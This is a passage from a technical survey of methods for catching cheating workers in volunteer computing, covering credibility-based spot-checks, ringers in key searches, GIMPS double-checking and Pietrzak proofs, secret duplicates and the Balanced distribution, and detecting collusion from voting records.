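The supervisor can also use the votes as checks. When a task reaches the threshold, the supervisor credits each worker who voted for the winning result with a passed check and treats the rest as having failed one. If every task goes to at least two workers, every result becomes a check, and k grows ten times as fast as it does at a check rate of 10%. Sarmenta warned against doing this with ordinary majority votes, because saboteurs could outvote honest workers and get them banned. The supervisor needs some normal spot-checks first to estimate how credible each worker's votes are.

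### The simulations

To test the scheme, Sarmenta simulated 200 workers on a job of 10 batches with 10,000 tasks each. Each point on his graphs averages 100 such jobs and could take hours to compute on a single machine, according to *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. He therefore ran the simulations on Bayanihan itself, using PCs and workstations across the MIT campus.

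With 20% saboteurs and a check rate of 10%, the credibility scheme reached an error rate of 1 in a million at a slowdown of about 3. Caught saboteurs could return at the start of the next batch, but with a clean slate and no credibility. Voting takes far longer to reach the same error rate:

| Method | Slowdown for an error rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| Voting until m results match | about 32 |
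| Voting until one answer leads by m | about 16 |
| Credibility, with blacklisting within each batch | about 3 |
| Credibility, no blacklisting, spot-checks only | about 3.5 |
| Credibility, no blacklisting, votes also used as checks | about 2.5 |

The two voting figures are theoretical because neither method got near that error rate in a practical simulation. The supervisor needs 26 matching results for each task under the majority formula, which takes an average of 26/0.8, or about 32, copies.

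Without spot-checks, the credibility scheme becomes voting until one answer leads by m votes. If each result is right with probability 80%, each vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by four, so a lead of ten makes them about a million to one. Each new vote adds an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the right answer's lead, so reaching a lead of ten takes 16 or 17 votes on average.

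The credibility scheme also became faster during a job. The tenth batch took less time than the first for the same error rate, because by then the honest workers had passed many checks and the supervisor accepted their results with fewer copies. Where the target was modest, spot-checks alone were sometimes enough and the slowdown stayed below 2. The average error rate did not exceed Sarmenta's limit in any of the settings he tried.

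With an error rate of one in a million, the simulated job of 100,000 tasks would have 0.1 wrong results on average, so up to one job in ten would contain an error. If a single error would ruin the job and the project can accept only a 1% risk, it needs a limit of one in ten million.

### Saboteurs who break the rules

Sarmenta's simulated saboteurs behaved exactly as his formulas assume. The simulations are therefore good evidence that his mathematics is correct, but they cannot show how well the scheme would work against people who behave differently. He listed several such cases as open problems.

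Sarmenta first assumed that a saboteur's s stays constant. A real one might work honestly for most of a batch and then falsify everything near the end, and Sarmenta suspected that this would do more damage. With spot-checks, backtracking and blacklisting alone, this timing makes almost no difference. A saboteur who falsifies his last ten tasks at a check rate of 10% escapes with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so the supervisor accepts 3.5 false results from him on average. That is slightly less than the 3.7 he could average at best by scattering false results through the batch.

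Credibility scores give a saboteur more reason to wait before cheating, because the supervisor trusts him most after a long run of honest work. Suppose the supervisor aims for an error rate of 0.2% in the simulated job. With f at 20%, a worker who has passed 46 checks is credible enough that his results need no second copy. Until then most tasks go to two workers, so he handles about 110 tasks a batch, 11 of them checks, and reaches 46 checks around the fifth batch. If all 40 saboteurs work honestly until the last ten tasks of the tenth batch and then falsify everything, about 14 of them escape and leave 140 wrong results. The error rate in that batch is 1.4%, seven times the target. The rate over all ten batches is only 0.14%, but that doesn't help much if each batch builds on the one before and the last one produces the final answer.

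In *Optimal Spot-Checking for Delayed Attack on Desktop Grid Systems*, Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues (2013) call this a delayed attack and write that existing defenses, including using votes as checks, do not work well against it. Sarmenta had suggested checking more often toward the end of a batch, or counting only a worker's most recent passed checks so that nobody could build up unlimited trust. Limiting trust this way also means running more second copies of honest workers' tasks.

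The error rates measured on volunteers' computers also tended to change over time, so a clean record predicts future errors less reliably than the formulas suggest. A later version of the same study traces the errors to failures in reading or writing data, which gives no reason to suspect sabotage. However, the errors were not correlated between machines, so the assumption of independence looks reasonable for ordinary faults.

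Independence is a much less reasonable assumption for saboteurs. Sarmenta allowed their wrong answers to match but assumed that they did not agree on which tasks to falsify. Suppose 20% of workers are saboteurs and each falsifies 10% of their tasks. If they choose the tasks independently, the fault rate is 2% and three-way voting reduces the error rate to 0.12%. If they all choose the same 10% of tasks, each of those tasks has a fault rate of 20%, and voting accepts the wrong answer on 10.4% of them. The overall error rate is then about 1%, nearly nine times as high.

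Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues call simple majority voting powerless against volunteers who collude. Using votes as checks makes the problem worse, because it bases trust in a worker on whether they voted with the majority. This assumes the majority is right, and Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues point out in *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems* that colluding workers can break that assumption. Each vote the colluders win raises their own credibility and marks the honest workers in the minority as cheats.

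Finally, the worker must not know which tasks are checks, and Sarmenta's own system did not meet this requirement. At the start of each batch, the Bayanihan server computed the answer to one randomly chosen task and used that task for every check. Ordinary tasks rarely came to the same worker twice, so a worker who kept a list of his tasks could identify the check when it reappeared. At a check rate of 10%, this takes 20 tasks on average. In a batch where each worker gets about 55 tasks, a saboteur could work honestly for the first 20, then answer the check correctly whenever it came up and falsify the other tasks without risk. Two saboteurs who compared their lists could identify the check sooner.

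Sarmenta knew of this weakness and proposed using several such tasks, or waiting until a result arrived to decide whether to check it. If a task divides into independent parts, as an image does, the supervisor could instead recompute a small part of every result, leaving no special task for workers to recognize. *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing* (Watanabe and Fukushi, 2010) keeps the planted tasks but revises the credibility formula to allow for workers who can sometimes recognize them.

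Key searches are harder to spot-check, because a worker who always reports the usual answer, "not found", will pass any check on a range without a key. The supervisor needs ranges that contain a key, but it usually knows of few or none, and workers would soon recognize those few. Sarmenta concluded that spot-checks were unreliable here and suggested repeating the search until an honest worker finds the key. With 20% saboteurs, this takes an average of only 1.25 passes through all the ranges. But if the project pays for each range, it also pays the workers who never searched.

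## Ringers: Golle and Mironov's planted answers in key searches

In 2001, Golle and Mironov found a way to check key searches even in ranges that contain no real key. The supervisor adds a few extra inputs to every range for the worker to find, and pays him only if he finds them.

A typical case is a search for a key to DES, an old encryption standard with 56-bit keys. The supervisor has a piece of text and its encrypted form, the target, and wants the key that turns the text into the target. If the supervisor divides the keys into ranges of 2^30, or about a billion, there are 67 million ranges, and only one contains the right key. A worker encrypts the text with every key in his range and compares each output with the target. If he tries no keys and reports "nothing found", he is wrong about once in 67 million times.

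Encryption acts here as a one-way function. Anyone can quickly compute the output for a given input, but the only practical way to find an input for a given output is to try one input after another. The worker also runs a screener, a small program that checks each input and its output and saves the inputs the supervisor has asked for. In an unprotected search, the screener saves at most one key. Golle and Mironov's schemes have it save more inputs, so that an honest worker can return evidence of his work.

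The schemes offer two kinds of guarantee. The first, the financial property, holds if a worker cannot earn more for his effort by cheating than by doing the work. This discourages cheating, but the supervisor still doesn't know how much of a range a worker has searched. The second, the coverage constant, is the share of the range completed by a rational cheat, who keeps weighing the effort he would save by stopping against the pay he might lose.

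### Magic numbers

The first scheme has only the financial property. The supervisor declares some outputs to be magic, for example those whose last 23 bits are zero. About one output in 8 million qualifies, so a range of 2^30 keys contains 128 magic outputs on average. The worker sends back every input that produces one. For each input, the supervisor computes the output to confirm that it is magic, checks that the input lies in the worker's range, and pays a fixed amount.

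These finds only measure progress and have no value of their own. Because the function is one-way, a worker can find them only by trying keys, and each takes the same effort on average. If he searches half the range, he finds about 64 and earns half the pay, so he gains nothing by claiming to have searched more.

The supervisor still can't tell whether the worker finished. The number of magic outputs in a range varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 when the average is 128. A worker who returns 117 may have searched the whole range and been slightly unlucky, or he may have skipped 9% of it, and the key could be in that 9%. With 12,800 milestones the standard deviation would fall to 0.9% of the average, but the worker would have to send back 100 times as many inputs.

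### Basic ringers

The supervisor can remove this uncertainty by choosing the milestones itself:

1. It picks n random inputs from the worker's range, keeps them secret and computes their outputs. These inputs are the ringers.
2. It sends the worker the n outputs, mixed with the target.
3. The worker's screener saves every input whose output is on the list.
4. The supervisor pays only if all n ringers come back.

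A worker who decides in advance to search a share p of the range finds all n ringers with probability p^n. If there are ten ringers and he searches half the range, that probability is about one in 1,000. Ringers therefore work very well against a worker who stops without looking at what he has found.

But the worker can stop early by counting the ringers he finds. His list has eleven outputs, and the target is almost certainly in someone else's range, so after ten finds he knows he has all the ringers and can stop without risking his pay. The ten ringers divide his range into eleven gaps of equal average length, and he skips the last one, so on average he searches 10/11 of the range, or 91%. Golle and Mironov give the coverage constant as 1 − 1/n, or 90%, but the exact average is 1 − 1/(n + 1). If every worker stopped early in this way, the search would miss the key about one time in eleven.

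Adding ringers helps only slowly. To bring the skipped part down to 0.1% the supervisor would need about 1,000 of them for each task.

### Bogus ringers

The third scheme hides the number of ringers from the worker. In Carbunar and Tripunitara's restatement in *Payments for Outsourced Computations*, the supervisor sends 2n outputs besides the target. Some are true ringers, and the rest are bogus ones that no input in the worker's range produces. Bogus ringers are easy to make when outputs are long, because a random 64-bit value has only about one chance in 17 billion of matching the output of any of a billion inputs.

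The supervisor draws the number of true ringers at random between n + 1 and 2n, with each number half as likely as the one before. If n is 10, there are 11 true ringers half the time, 12 a quarter of the time, and 20 about once in 1,000 tasks. The worker must return every true ringer to be paid.

Until he has found 11, he knows that at least one is missing. After that he has to guess. By Bayes' rule, if he has found j ringers in a share p of the range, the probability that none is left is about

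((1 + p)/2)^(j + 1).

Suppose he has found 11 and searched 90% of the range. The formula gives 0.95^12, or 54%. If he stops, he saves a tenth of the work and has a 46% chance of losing all his pay. At 99% of the range, he would save 1% of the work and have a 6% chance of losing his pay. A worker whose pay covers his costs should carry on in both cases. He can stop safely only if he has found all 20.

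Golle and Mironov's theorem puts the coverage constant at

1 − 1/(n × 2^(n+1)) − (4/n)^n.

For n = 10, the two subtracted terms are 0.005% and 0.010%, which leaves over 99.98%. The supervisor sends twice as many outputs as with ten basic ringers, and the skipped part falls from about 9% to less than 0.02%. The first term covers the case where all 2n outputs are true, which has a probability of about 1/2^n. The worker then finds the last one with about 1/(2n) of the range still to go.

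The theorem is much less useful for small n. At n = 5 the second term is 33%, so the guaranteed coverage is only 67%, less than the 80% that the paper's formula gives for five basic ringers. At n = 4 the bound is negative. The weakness is in the bound more than in the scheme. With n = 5, all ten outputs are true about once in 31 tasks, and the worker then skips one eleventh of the range on average. If his pay is well above his costs, so that he stops early only when he is certain he has found every ringer, he skips about 0.3% of the work overall. A supervisor who wants to rely on the theorem should still use an n of at least 8. At n = 8 the bound is 99.6%.

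### Magic ringers

With bogus ringers, a worker still knows which of the listed outputs he has matched, and occasionally he can be sure he has matched them all. Magic ringers remove that certainty by combining planted inputs with magic numbers. The supervisor picks a secret input as before, but describes its output only loosely, so that other inputs in the range match by chance. The worker has to return every match, and he can't tell which ones the supervisor knows.

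Suppose the supervisor publishes only the last 26 bits of the output. In a range of 2^30 inputs, about 16 others will produce outputs ending in the same bits, so the worker will find about 17 matches, but nobody, including the supervisor, knows the exact number in advance. If the worker stops after 90% of the range, there is a 10% chance that the secret input is in the part he skipped. The risk is proportional to the work he saves, so stopping early loses him money on average as long as the pay exceeds the cost of the work.

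If a worker is lucky enough to have found 30 matches by the 90% mark, the secret input is among them with a probability of about 95%, and he might stop there if his costs are more than half his pay. The supervisor can plant more inputs to prevent this. With ten secret inputs, stopping at 90% fails 65% of the time, but the worker has about 170 matches to send back.

The schemes need very little communication. For one range of a billion keys, and leaving out the target, the examples above come to:

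| Scheme | Sent to the worker | Sent back | Outputs the supervisor computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic numbers, 128 expected | one rule | about 128 inputs | about 128 |
| Basic ringers, n = 10 | 10 outputs | 10 inputs | 10 |
| Bogus ringers, n = 10 | 20 outputs | 11 to 20 inputs, usually 11 or 12 | 11 to 20 |
| Magic ringers, one secret input | one partial output | about 17 inputs | 1 |

Even 128 outputs are nothing next to the billion that the worker computes, or the second billion that replication would take.

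### Finding the key and keeping it

Ringers show that a worker has searched his range, but not that he reported what he found. If he finds the real key and knows which of the listed outputs is the target, he can return all his ringers, collect his pay and keep the key.

In a public code-breaking contest, everyone knows the target. If the target is secret, a lone worker with ten basic ringers finds eleven outputs and can't tell which one is the target. If he holds one back at random, ten times out of eleven he withholds a ringer and loses his pay. But two workers can identify the target by comparing their lists, because it is the only output on both.

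Comparing lists doesn't help colluding workers skip work, because each worker has his own ringers and knowing another worker's outputs doesn't help him locate his own inputs. Szajda, Lawson and Owen, in *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations* (2003), therefore consider ringers in this kind of key search effective even when workers collude. This is right for lazy workers, but not for workers who want to hide a find. The supervisor must also make new bogus ringers for every worker. A true ringer's input lies in only one range, so if the supervisor reused bogus ringers, workers would know that any output on two lists, other than the target, was bogus.

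In *Searching for High-Value Rare Events with Uncheatable Grid Computing*, Du and Goodrich (2005) call workers who keep valuable finds to themselves "hoarding" clients. They propose chaff injection for searches in which groups of workers may be lazy, hoard, or both. Blurring can also help against hoarding. If the supervisor publishes only part of the target, a worker who finds the key cannot distinguish it from accidental matches unless he learns the whole target from another source.

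Carbunar and Tripunitara consider the opposite risk, that the worker finds every ringer and the supervisor doesn't pay. In their first scheme, a bank signs a payment that the supervisor locks with a key made from the true ringers, so the worker can collect only after finding them all. Before starting, the worker can spot-check the supervisor by asking to see a few of the pieces that make up the key, but small samples often miss rare cheating. If one piece in 200 is bad, ten checks find it only 5% of the time, and a single bad piece makes the payment worthless.

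Their second scheme lets the worker recover the payment with some pieces missing. This protects him better from invalid pieces but lets him stop before the end of the range. In the third, the supervisor reveals all the pieces but one and proves that the last is valid without disclosing it. The worker needs that last piece to be paid and can get it only by finding the ringers that hide it.

### When ringers are hard to make

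Ringers require outputs with many possible values. In a billion-key search with 16-bit outputs, the worker would have to return about 16,000 matching inputs for each listed output. If the output were only yes or no, as in a search for an alien signal, the worker could not use it to identify the planted inputs.

The supervisor must also be able to produce convincing ringers with little computation. Szajda and colleagues show how easily this fails in a second version of the DES search, where the supervisor has an encrypted message but not the original text. The worker decrypts the message with each key and reports any key that yields plausible text, so a ringer must be a wrong key that also yields plausible text. Finding such keys may take more computation than giving every task to two workers, and if the message is long enough, none exist.

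Szajda and colleagues tried to extend planting to optimization problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The supervisor can't plant a mediocre route, because a worker who finds many shorter ones will recognize the plant and can return it while withholding the better routes. If the supervisor finds good routes with a quick approximate method, the worker can run the same method to see which ones to expect.

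Their solution is to plant results from earlier tasks. The supervisor first assigns each task in a small share of the work to two workers and compares their results. It keeps the best routes that both workers agree on and plants them in the remaining tasks. A small share yields enough routes to plant. If the best routes are spread evenly over the tasks, the first 2% of tasks will almost certainly contain at least 100 of the 10,000 best.

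The wording of the request also matters, because asking for routes of certain exact lengths reveals the plants. If the supervisor asks for the ten best routes in a range that has many good ones, the plants may not make the list, and the supervisor cannot tell whether the worker found them. Szajda and colleagues prefer to ask for every route below a cutoff length. This keeps the plants hidden, and an honest worker always returns them, though he may return many other routes too.

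If the first wave is 2% of the tasks, the whole job requires 1.02 times the original work instead of double. But a single job takes at least twice as long, because the second wave cannot start until the first is finished. The supervisor can run several jobs at once to keep the workers busy.

Workers can identify some plants by comparing results, although Szajda and colleagues regard the method as resistant to collusion because even a small stock of plants can be combined in many ways. A real route belongs to only one range, so a route that two workers find in separate ranges must be a plant. Suppose the supervisor has 100 good routes and gives each worker five at random. If ten workers compare results, each can expect to recognize about 37% of his plants. The scheme therefore needs a large stock of plants or workers who don't communicate.

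Golle and Mironov treat Monte Carlo simulations in a similar way. These simulations repeat a random experiment many times and count how often something happens. Their random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same run. The supervisor does the run for one seed itself, then sends each worker that seed among, say, 19 others and asks for all 20 results.

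The known seed that Szajda and colleagues call a ringer is really an ordinary known-answer check. The worker sees the input and has to produce the output, whereas in a key search he sees the output and has to find the input. This makes the check weaker. A worker who skips half the seeds is caught half the time, while one who skips half a key range with ten ringers is almost always caught. The supervisor also uses the same known seed for every task, so any two workers can find it by comparing lists. A separate seed for each worker would prevent that, but the supervisor would have to do a twentieth of all the work itself.

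### GIMPS and work that runs in sequence

All these methods plant something among many independent inputs, so they don't work when each step of a task needs the result of the step before. Szajda and colleagues give the example of the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer project that George Woltman founded in 1996. It looks for primes of the form 2^P − 1 and has found 18 of the 52 known.

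For most of its history GIMPS used the Lucas-Lehmer test. The volunteer's computer starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 2^P − 1. After P − 2 rounds, the remainder is 0 if and only if 2^P − 1 is prime. For P = 7 the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, so 127 is prime. For the largest known prime, which GIMPS announced in October 2024, P is 136,279,841, so the test takes 136 million squarings of numbers with up to 41 million digits.

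As in a key search, a cheat who skips the work and reports "not prime" is nearly always right. A candidate with P near 10 million has about one chance in 92,000 of being prime after a search for small factors has found none, according to a formula in GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*. GIMPS therefore also asks for the residue, the last 64 bits of the final number, which can be computed only by running the whole test, as far as anyone knows.

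GIMPS could check a residue only by replication with a quorum of two, which it called double-checking. False claims to have found a prime were never much of a danger, because they are rare enough for GIMPS to check each one on several machines with different programs. *Introductory stuff*, a page of questions and answers on Prime-Wiki, explains that to get a false "not prime" past the double-check, a cheat needs an accomplice who tests the same number and returns the same false result. Credit for the first test was provisional until the second agreed with it.

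Most wrong residues probably weren't caused by cheating. According to GIMPS, about 1.5% of tests were wrong even when the program had detected no serious errors, and about half were wrong when it had. To guard against bugs in its software, the project started each test with the digits of the number shifted by a random amount. The shift doesn't affect the answer, but it changes the data used in the arithmetic, so a bug would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong residue twice.

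Double-checking took as much computing as the first test and usually came about eight years later. Until then, a cheat could keep his place in the rankings, and a prime that the first test had missed would stay hidden.

Szajda and colleagues proposed a check for this kind of work that takes less computation. A group of workers shares slightly fewer tests than it has members, for example four tests among five workers. The supervisor cuts each test into segments. In every segment, two of the five workers do the same piece of work. The supervisor compares their results, then shuffles the current values among the workers for the next segment. This takes 1.25 times the original work. If nobody colludes, a worker who cheats in all ten of ten segments has a 99.4% chance of being caught.

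However, a worker who cheats only once has a 60% chance of escaping detection, and in a sequential test one wrong value ruins everything after it, even if honest workers do the rest. The workers also have to wait for each other at the end of each segment, which is awkward when volunteers can switch off their computers at any time.

### Proofs instead of second tests

GIMPS improved its checking in two stages. In 2018 it began using the Fermat probable-prime test, which also uses a long series of squarings, for first-time checks. Robert Gerbicz had devised an error check for this test that catches almost all hardware faults. Like a checksum, the error check does not stop forgery, so GIMPS still needed double-checks to catch forged results and software bugs.

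On 10 September 2020 GIMPS released a version of its program that produces a proof along with the result, using a method from the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. GIMPS says that checking a proof takes less than 0.5% of the work of repeating the test, and it expected the change to nearly double its output in the long run. The added burden on volunteers is mainly storage and bandwidth. GIMPS's *New features in Version 30.1/30.2/30.3 of prime95.exe* warns that the program needs a lot of temporary disk space and has to upload a large file. On 8 April 2021 the server stopped handing out first-time Lucas-Lehmer tests.

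The proof works by repeatedly halving the claim. Suppose a volunteer says that squaring x a total of T times gives y, where all numbers are remainders after division by the candidate N:

1. He sends z, the value he had halfway through. There are now two claims, that T/2 squarings lead from x to z, and that T/2 squarings lead from z to y.
2. The verifier picks a random number r after seeing z.
3. Both sides merge the two claims into one, that T/2 squarings lead from x^r × z to z^r × y. If both claims are true, so is this one. If either is false, the merged claim is normally false too, except for a few unlucky values of r.
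4. They repeat the procedure with the merged claim until it is short enough for the verifier to check directly.

Eight rounds reduce the work to 1/256 of the squarings, or 0.4%, plus a little for the merging. The two sides don't need to be online together, because the program can compute r from a cryptographic hash of the values the volunteer has already fixed.

*Certifying Giant Nonprimes* (Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, 2023) shows that a determined volunteer can fake these proofs, which GIMPS describes as impossible to fake. The paper works out the attack for Proth numbers, which have the form k × 2^n + 1 and which another volunteer project, PrimeGrid, tests with the same kind of proof. If N is a Proth prime, the correct final result is −1. A saboteur instead reports 1, which would mean that N is not prime, and also reverses the sign of the halfway value. If r is odd, the two wrong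 signs cancel out and the merged claim is true. If r is even, he tries again in the next round. He fails only if r is even in every round, and the chance of that is about one in 31 million when n is around 31 million.

The attack doesn't help a lazy worker, because he needs the true halfway values to reverse their signs and can get them only by running the test. It helps only a saboteur who has found a prime and wants the project to reject it, like the hoarder in the key search. If he kept quiet, the server would eventually give the number to someone else, but a false proof would stop the project from reassigning it. He would give up the $3,000 that GIMPS pays for a new prime, so the danger is probably small.

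Hoffmann and colleagues report that both projects knew of the weakness and used the proofs more or less as a checksum against accidental errors. They add a few tests that fix the weakness for Proth numbers. In their example, the largest Proth prime then known, the volunteer does about 13,000 extra multiplications and the verifier about 10,000, compared with 31 million to repeat the test. The proof is 102 megabytes. They leave a similar fix for Mersenne numbers as an open problem.

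Proofs also can't help with tests that volunteers finished before 2020, because those tests left only a residue. By September 2025 GIMPS had tested every exponent below about 140 million at least once, but had verified all those below only about 80 million. It is still verifying the rest by running the old tests a second time.

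## Checks made from ordinary tasks: secret duplicates and sampling after commitment

GIMPS is still repeating its old tests because a second test checks the answer, which ringers do not. Anderson told Biersdorfer in 2001 that Golle and Mironov's method shows that a volunteer's computer did all its work, but not that the answer it returns is correct. Repeating every task would check both but double the work.

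In *Secure Distributed Computing in a Commercial Environment* (2001), the published version of *Distributed Computing with Payout*, Golle and Stubblebine proposed giving only some tasks to more than one worker and keeping secret which ones. Because each check is an ordinary task, a worker cannot recognize it from the task itself.

### Secret duplicates

The supervisor chooses the number of copies of each task at random. It starts with one copy, adds another with probability c, and repeats this until a draw fails. A fraction 1 − c of the tasks therefore go out once, (1 − c)c go out twice, (1 − c)c² three times, and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − c) copies per task.

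With 1,000 tasks and c = 0.5, about 500 tasks go out once, 250 twice, 125 three times and the other 125 more often, for a total of 2,000 copies. Only 500 of these copies have no duplicate, so a worker who holds one copy of a task and returns a false result has a 25% chance of escaping detection. Otherwise, an honest worker's result will contradict his.

Now suppose he has two copies of the same task, under two different names, and returns the same false result for both. He escapes detection only if there is no third copy. A task with two copies contains one pair, one with three copies contains three pairs, and one with four contains six. The 1,000 tasks contain 2,000 pairs in total, of which 250 come from tasks with exactly two copies, so his chance of escaping is 12.5%.

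The same count works for any number of copies k. There are C(i, k) ways to pick k copies of a task that has i of them, so his chance of escaping is

(1 − c)c^(k − 1) / Σ (from i = k) C(i, k) × (1 − c)c^(i − 1) = (1 − c)^(k + 1),

and the supervisor catches him with probability 1 − (1 − c)^(k + 1).

With c = 0.5, the supervisor hands out as many copies as with plain duplication. Lower values of c save work. If c is 0.29, about 71% of tasks go out once, 21% twice and 8% more often, for an average of 1.41 copies per task. A cheat with one copy of a task then has an even chance of getting away with a false result, and about one chance in 1,000 of getting away with ten. A supervisor that recomputed half of all results itself would get the same protection, but with 50% extra work instead of 41%. Duplicates take less work because each comparison checks two workers at once.

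Comparing results only reveals that they disagree. The supervisor shouldn't settle the disagreement by vote, because a cheat with two copies would outvote an honest worker with one. It has to redo the task itself or give it to a worker it trusts. If a task went out only once, comparison can't detect a false result. The supervisor removes that result only if it catches the same cheat on another task and discards all his work, as in Sarmenta's blacklisting.

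Crynux's *Verifiable Secret Sampling* describes a current use of secret duplicates in a network that pays computer owners to run tasks. The network secretly sends a random share of tasks to three computers and compares the results. The customer's software must commit to a task number before the network returns the random seed for the sampling, so it can't choose a number to suit the seed.

### Two matching wrong answers

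Plain duplication always catches a cheat who works alone, but it never catches two colluders who receive both copies of a task. With a quorum of two, they can agree on any result, and no third worker sees the task. They also know they are safe, because they know there are only two copies.

Even a small group of colluders can get both copies of some tasks. If they make up a share p of the workers and the supervisor assigns copies at random, they get both copies of about p² of the tasks. In a project with a million tasks, 1% of the workers would get both copies of about 100 tasks, and 0.1% would get both copies of about one. One person can hold all of these workers' accounts. Szajda, Lawson and Owen point out in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations* (2005) that a dedicated individual can obtain hundreds of user names, and that SETI@home registered more than 5,000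 new ones on some days. BOINC does not send two copies of a job to the same volunteer, but this rule fails when a volunteer has several accounts that BOINC can't link.

The supervisor can make collusion riskier by sending the second copy of a task only after the first has come back. *New Methods of Uncheatable Grid Computing* recommends a scheme of this kind, although it means a longer wait. Szajda and colleagues object that colluders who control a fraction p of the workers will still get both copies of p² of the tasks. This is true, but they have to falsify the first copy before they know who will get the second. If they control 1% of the workers, they have a 99% chance of exposure each time they cheat. Delay therefore protects well against small groups, but much less well against a group that controls half the workers.

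### The same risk for any number of copies

Golle and Stubblebine's scheme also works against colluders, since they can't know whether anyone else has another copy. But it wastes some copies on extra protection for tasks that a cheat holds twice. With c = 0.5, his risk of being caught is 75% on a task he holds once and 87.5% on a task he holds twice, so if he knows the scheme, he will cheat only on tasks he holds once.

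A supervisor needs few duplicates if it ignores the possibility that cheats hold both copies of a task. If it sends a third of the tasks out twice and the rest once, it hands out four copies for every three tasks, and half of all copies have a twin. That gives a 50% chance of detection for 33% extra work. But anyone who gets both copies of a duplicated task can cheat on it undetected. To deter this, the supervisor needs some tasks with three copies, some with four to deter cheating by anyone who holds three, and so on. Szajda and colleagues prove that any scheme that also protects against colluders requires more work than the simple one. For a detection chance of α, the supervisor must hand out more than 2/(2 − α) copies per task.

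Their solution, the Balanced distribution, makes the risk the same for any number of copies. The share of tasks that go out i times is

(1 − α)/α × λ^i / i!, where λ = ln(1/(1 − α)).

This is a Poisson distribution with zero left out. The Poisson distribution describes, for example, how many calls reach a switchboard in a minute if callers act independently. It is useful here because a cheat cannot infer from the copies he holds how many others exist. Whether he has one copy or five, the number held by others still follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the chance that nobody else has one is e^(−λ), or 1 − α. The average number of copies per task is λ/α.

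For a million tasks, the methods compare as follows when the colluders hold only a small share of all copies:

| Method | Copies handed out | Caught with one copy | Caught with two copies | Caught with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain duplication | 2,000,000 | 100% | 0% | does not arise |
| Golle and Stubblebine, c = 0.5 | 2,000,000 | 75% | 87.5% | 94% |
| Balanced, α = 75% | 1,848,000 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
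| Balanced, α = 50% | 1,386,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Balanced distribution takes less work than plain duplication when α is below about 80%. Plain duplication is still better for a project that only needs to catch errors from broken hardware, because it exposes every isolated error, while the Balanced distribution with α at 50% misses half of them.

A project that wants at least two copies of every task can use a version that guarantees this minimum. For 100,000 tasks and an α of 50%, it needs 225,900 copies, 13% more than the 200,000 needed for plain duplication. A lone cheat's result is still certain to be compared with another, and two colluders who hold two copies of the same task now face a 50% chance that someone else has a third.

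Protection weakens slowly as the colluders' share of all copies, p, increases, because more of the remaining copies are in their own hands. The chance of catching them is

1 − (1 − α)^(1 − p).

With α at 50%, the chance of detecting colluding cheats falls to 46% if they control a tenth of the copies, 43% if they control a fifth and 29% if they control half. Comparing task lists helps them, but cheating remains risky unless they control nearly all the copies.

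Szajda and colleagues also looked for distributions that use fewer copies. For 100,000 tasks and a target detection chance of 50%, one such distribution sends almost every task out once or twice and a few tasks 20 times. This saves about 3,200 of the 138,600 copies that the Balanced distribution needs, but the supervisor has to compute 169 tasks itself instead of one. The chance of detecting colluders who hold a tenth of the copies can also be as low as 13%. A large group would expect to hold several copies of a task that went out 20 times, so if it holds only two, there are probably no others.

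The supervisor can't avoid computing a few tasks itself, because some task must have the most copies, and a cheat who holds all of them can't be caught by comparing results. With a million tasks and an α of 75%, the most copies any task gets is 11, and five tasks get that many. The supervisor can protect these five by computing two further tasks and sending each out 12 times. A cheat with 11 copies of a task then can't tell whether it is one of the five or a known-answer check with a twelfth copy elsewhere.

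### Finding colluders by how they vote

Projects that replicate every task can also use the record of who voted with whom as evidence. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) uses this record to look for colluders after the votes are in.

They assume that every task goes to three workers and that colluders can find out who else has the same task. The colluders falsify a task only if at least two of the three workers belong to their group, so they never lose a vote. If saboteurs make up a share f of the workers and each starts an attack with probability s, the error rate is

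3f²(1 − f)(1 − (1 − s)²) + f³(1 − (1 − s)³).

The first term covers tasks with two colluders and the second covers tasks with three. Both terms include an expression in s because all the colluders on a task attack if any one of them wants to. With f = 3.5% and s = 3.35%, about 240 accepted results in a million are wrong. The figure would be only about 4 if saboteurs falsified tasks independently at the same rate, and about 3,600 if the colluders attacked at every opportunity.

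The supervisor waits until each worker has completed around 30 tasks, then looks for colluders in three steps:

1. It counts the votes against each worker and picks out those who often lie alone. In a crowd where 10% of workers independently falsify half their results, an honest worker collects about 3 opposing votes in 30 tasks and a liar about 30.
2. It looks for votes lost by a worker who is not on that list. A normally reliable worker who loses two to one may have met two colluders. The supervisor sends the task to up to two more workers, chosen from those with the cleanest records. If the decision changes, it marks the two original winners as colluders.
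3. It returns to tasks on which all three workers agreed but all three have since turned out to be malicious, and has honest workers redo them.

In the first step, the supervisor measures how far each worker's record differs from everyone else's and combines these differences into a score for each worker, using a reputation algorithm from file-sharing networks. It then looks for a sharp rise in the scores instead of setting a fixed limit on the number of opposing votes.

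Silaghi and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers and 10,000 tasks, with 100 runs for each mix of saboteurs. The method worked best when colluders attacked on at least 30% of their opportunities, since frequent attacks leave more evidence. When they attacked on only 5%, it still reduced the error rate to about a tenth. The supervisor needed between three and four copies per task, compared with about 1.85 for the Balanced distribution at 75%.

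These results depend on three assumptions. Honest workers must be in the majority, or the workers who look reliable in the second step may be colluders. All workers must behave the same way throughout. The colluders must also not know about the method. If they did, they could attack only when they held all three copies of a task. If colluders made up 20% of the workers, they could then attack only 0.8% of tasks instead of 10.4%, but they would never outvote an honest worker, so the supervisor would have no reason to look again.

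Colluders can avoid detection this way because the number of copies is fixed. Under the Balanced distribution, colluders with three copies of a task can't be sure that there is no fourth. The scheme also doesn't need an honest majority, as long as the supervisor redoes disputed tasks itself.

### Sampling after commitment

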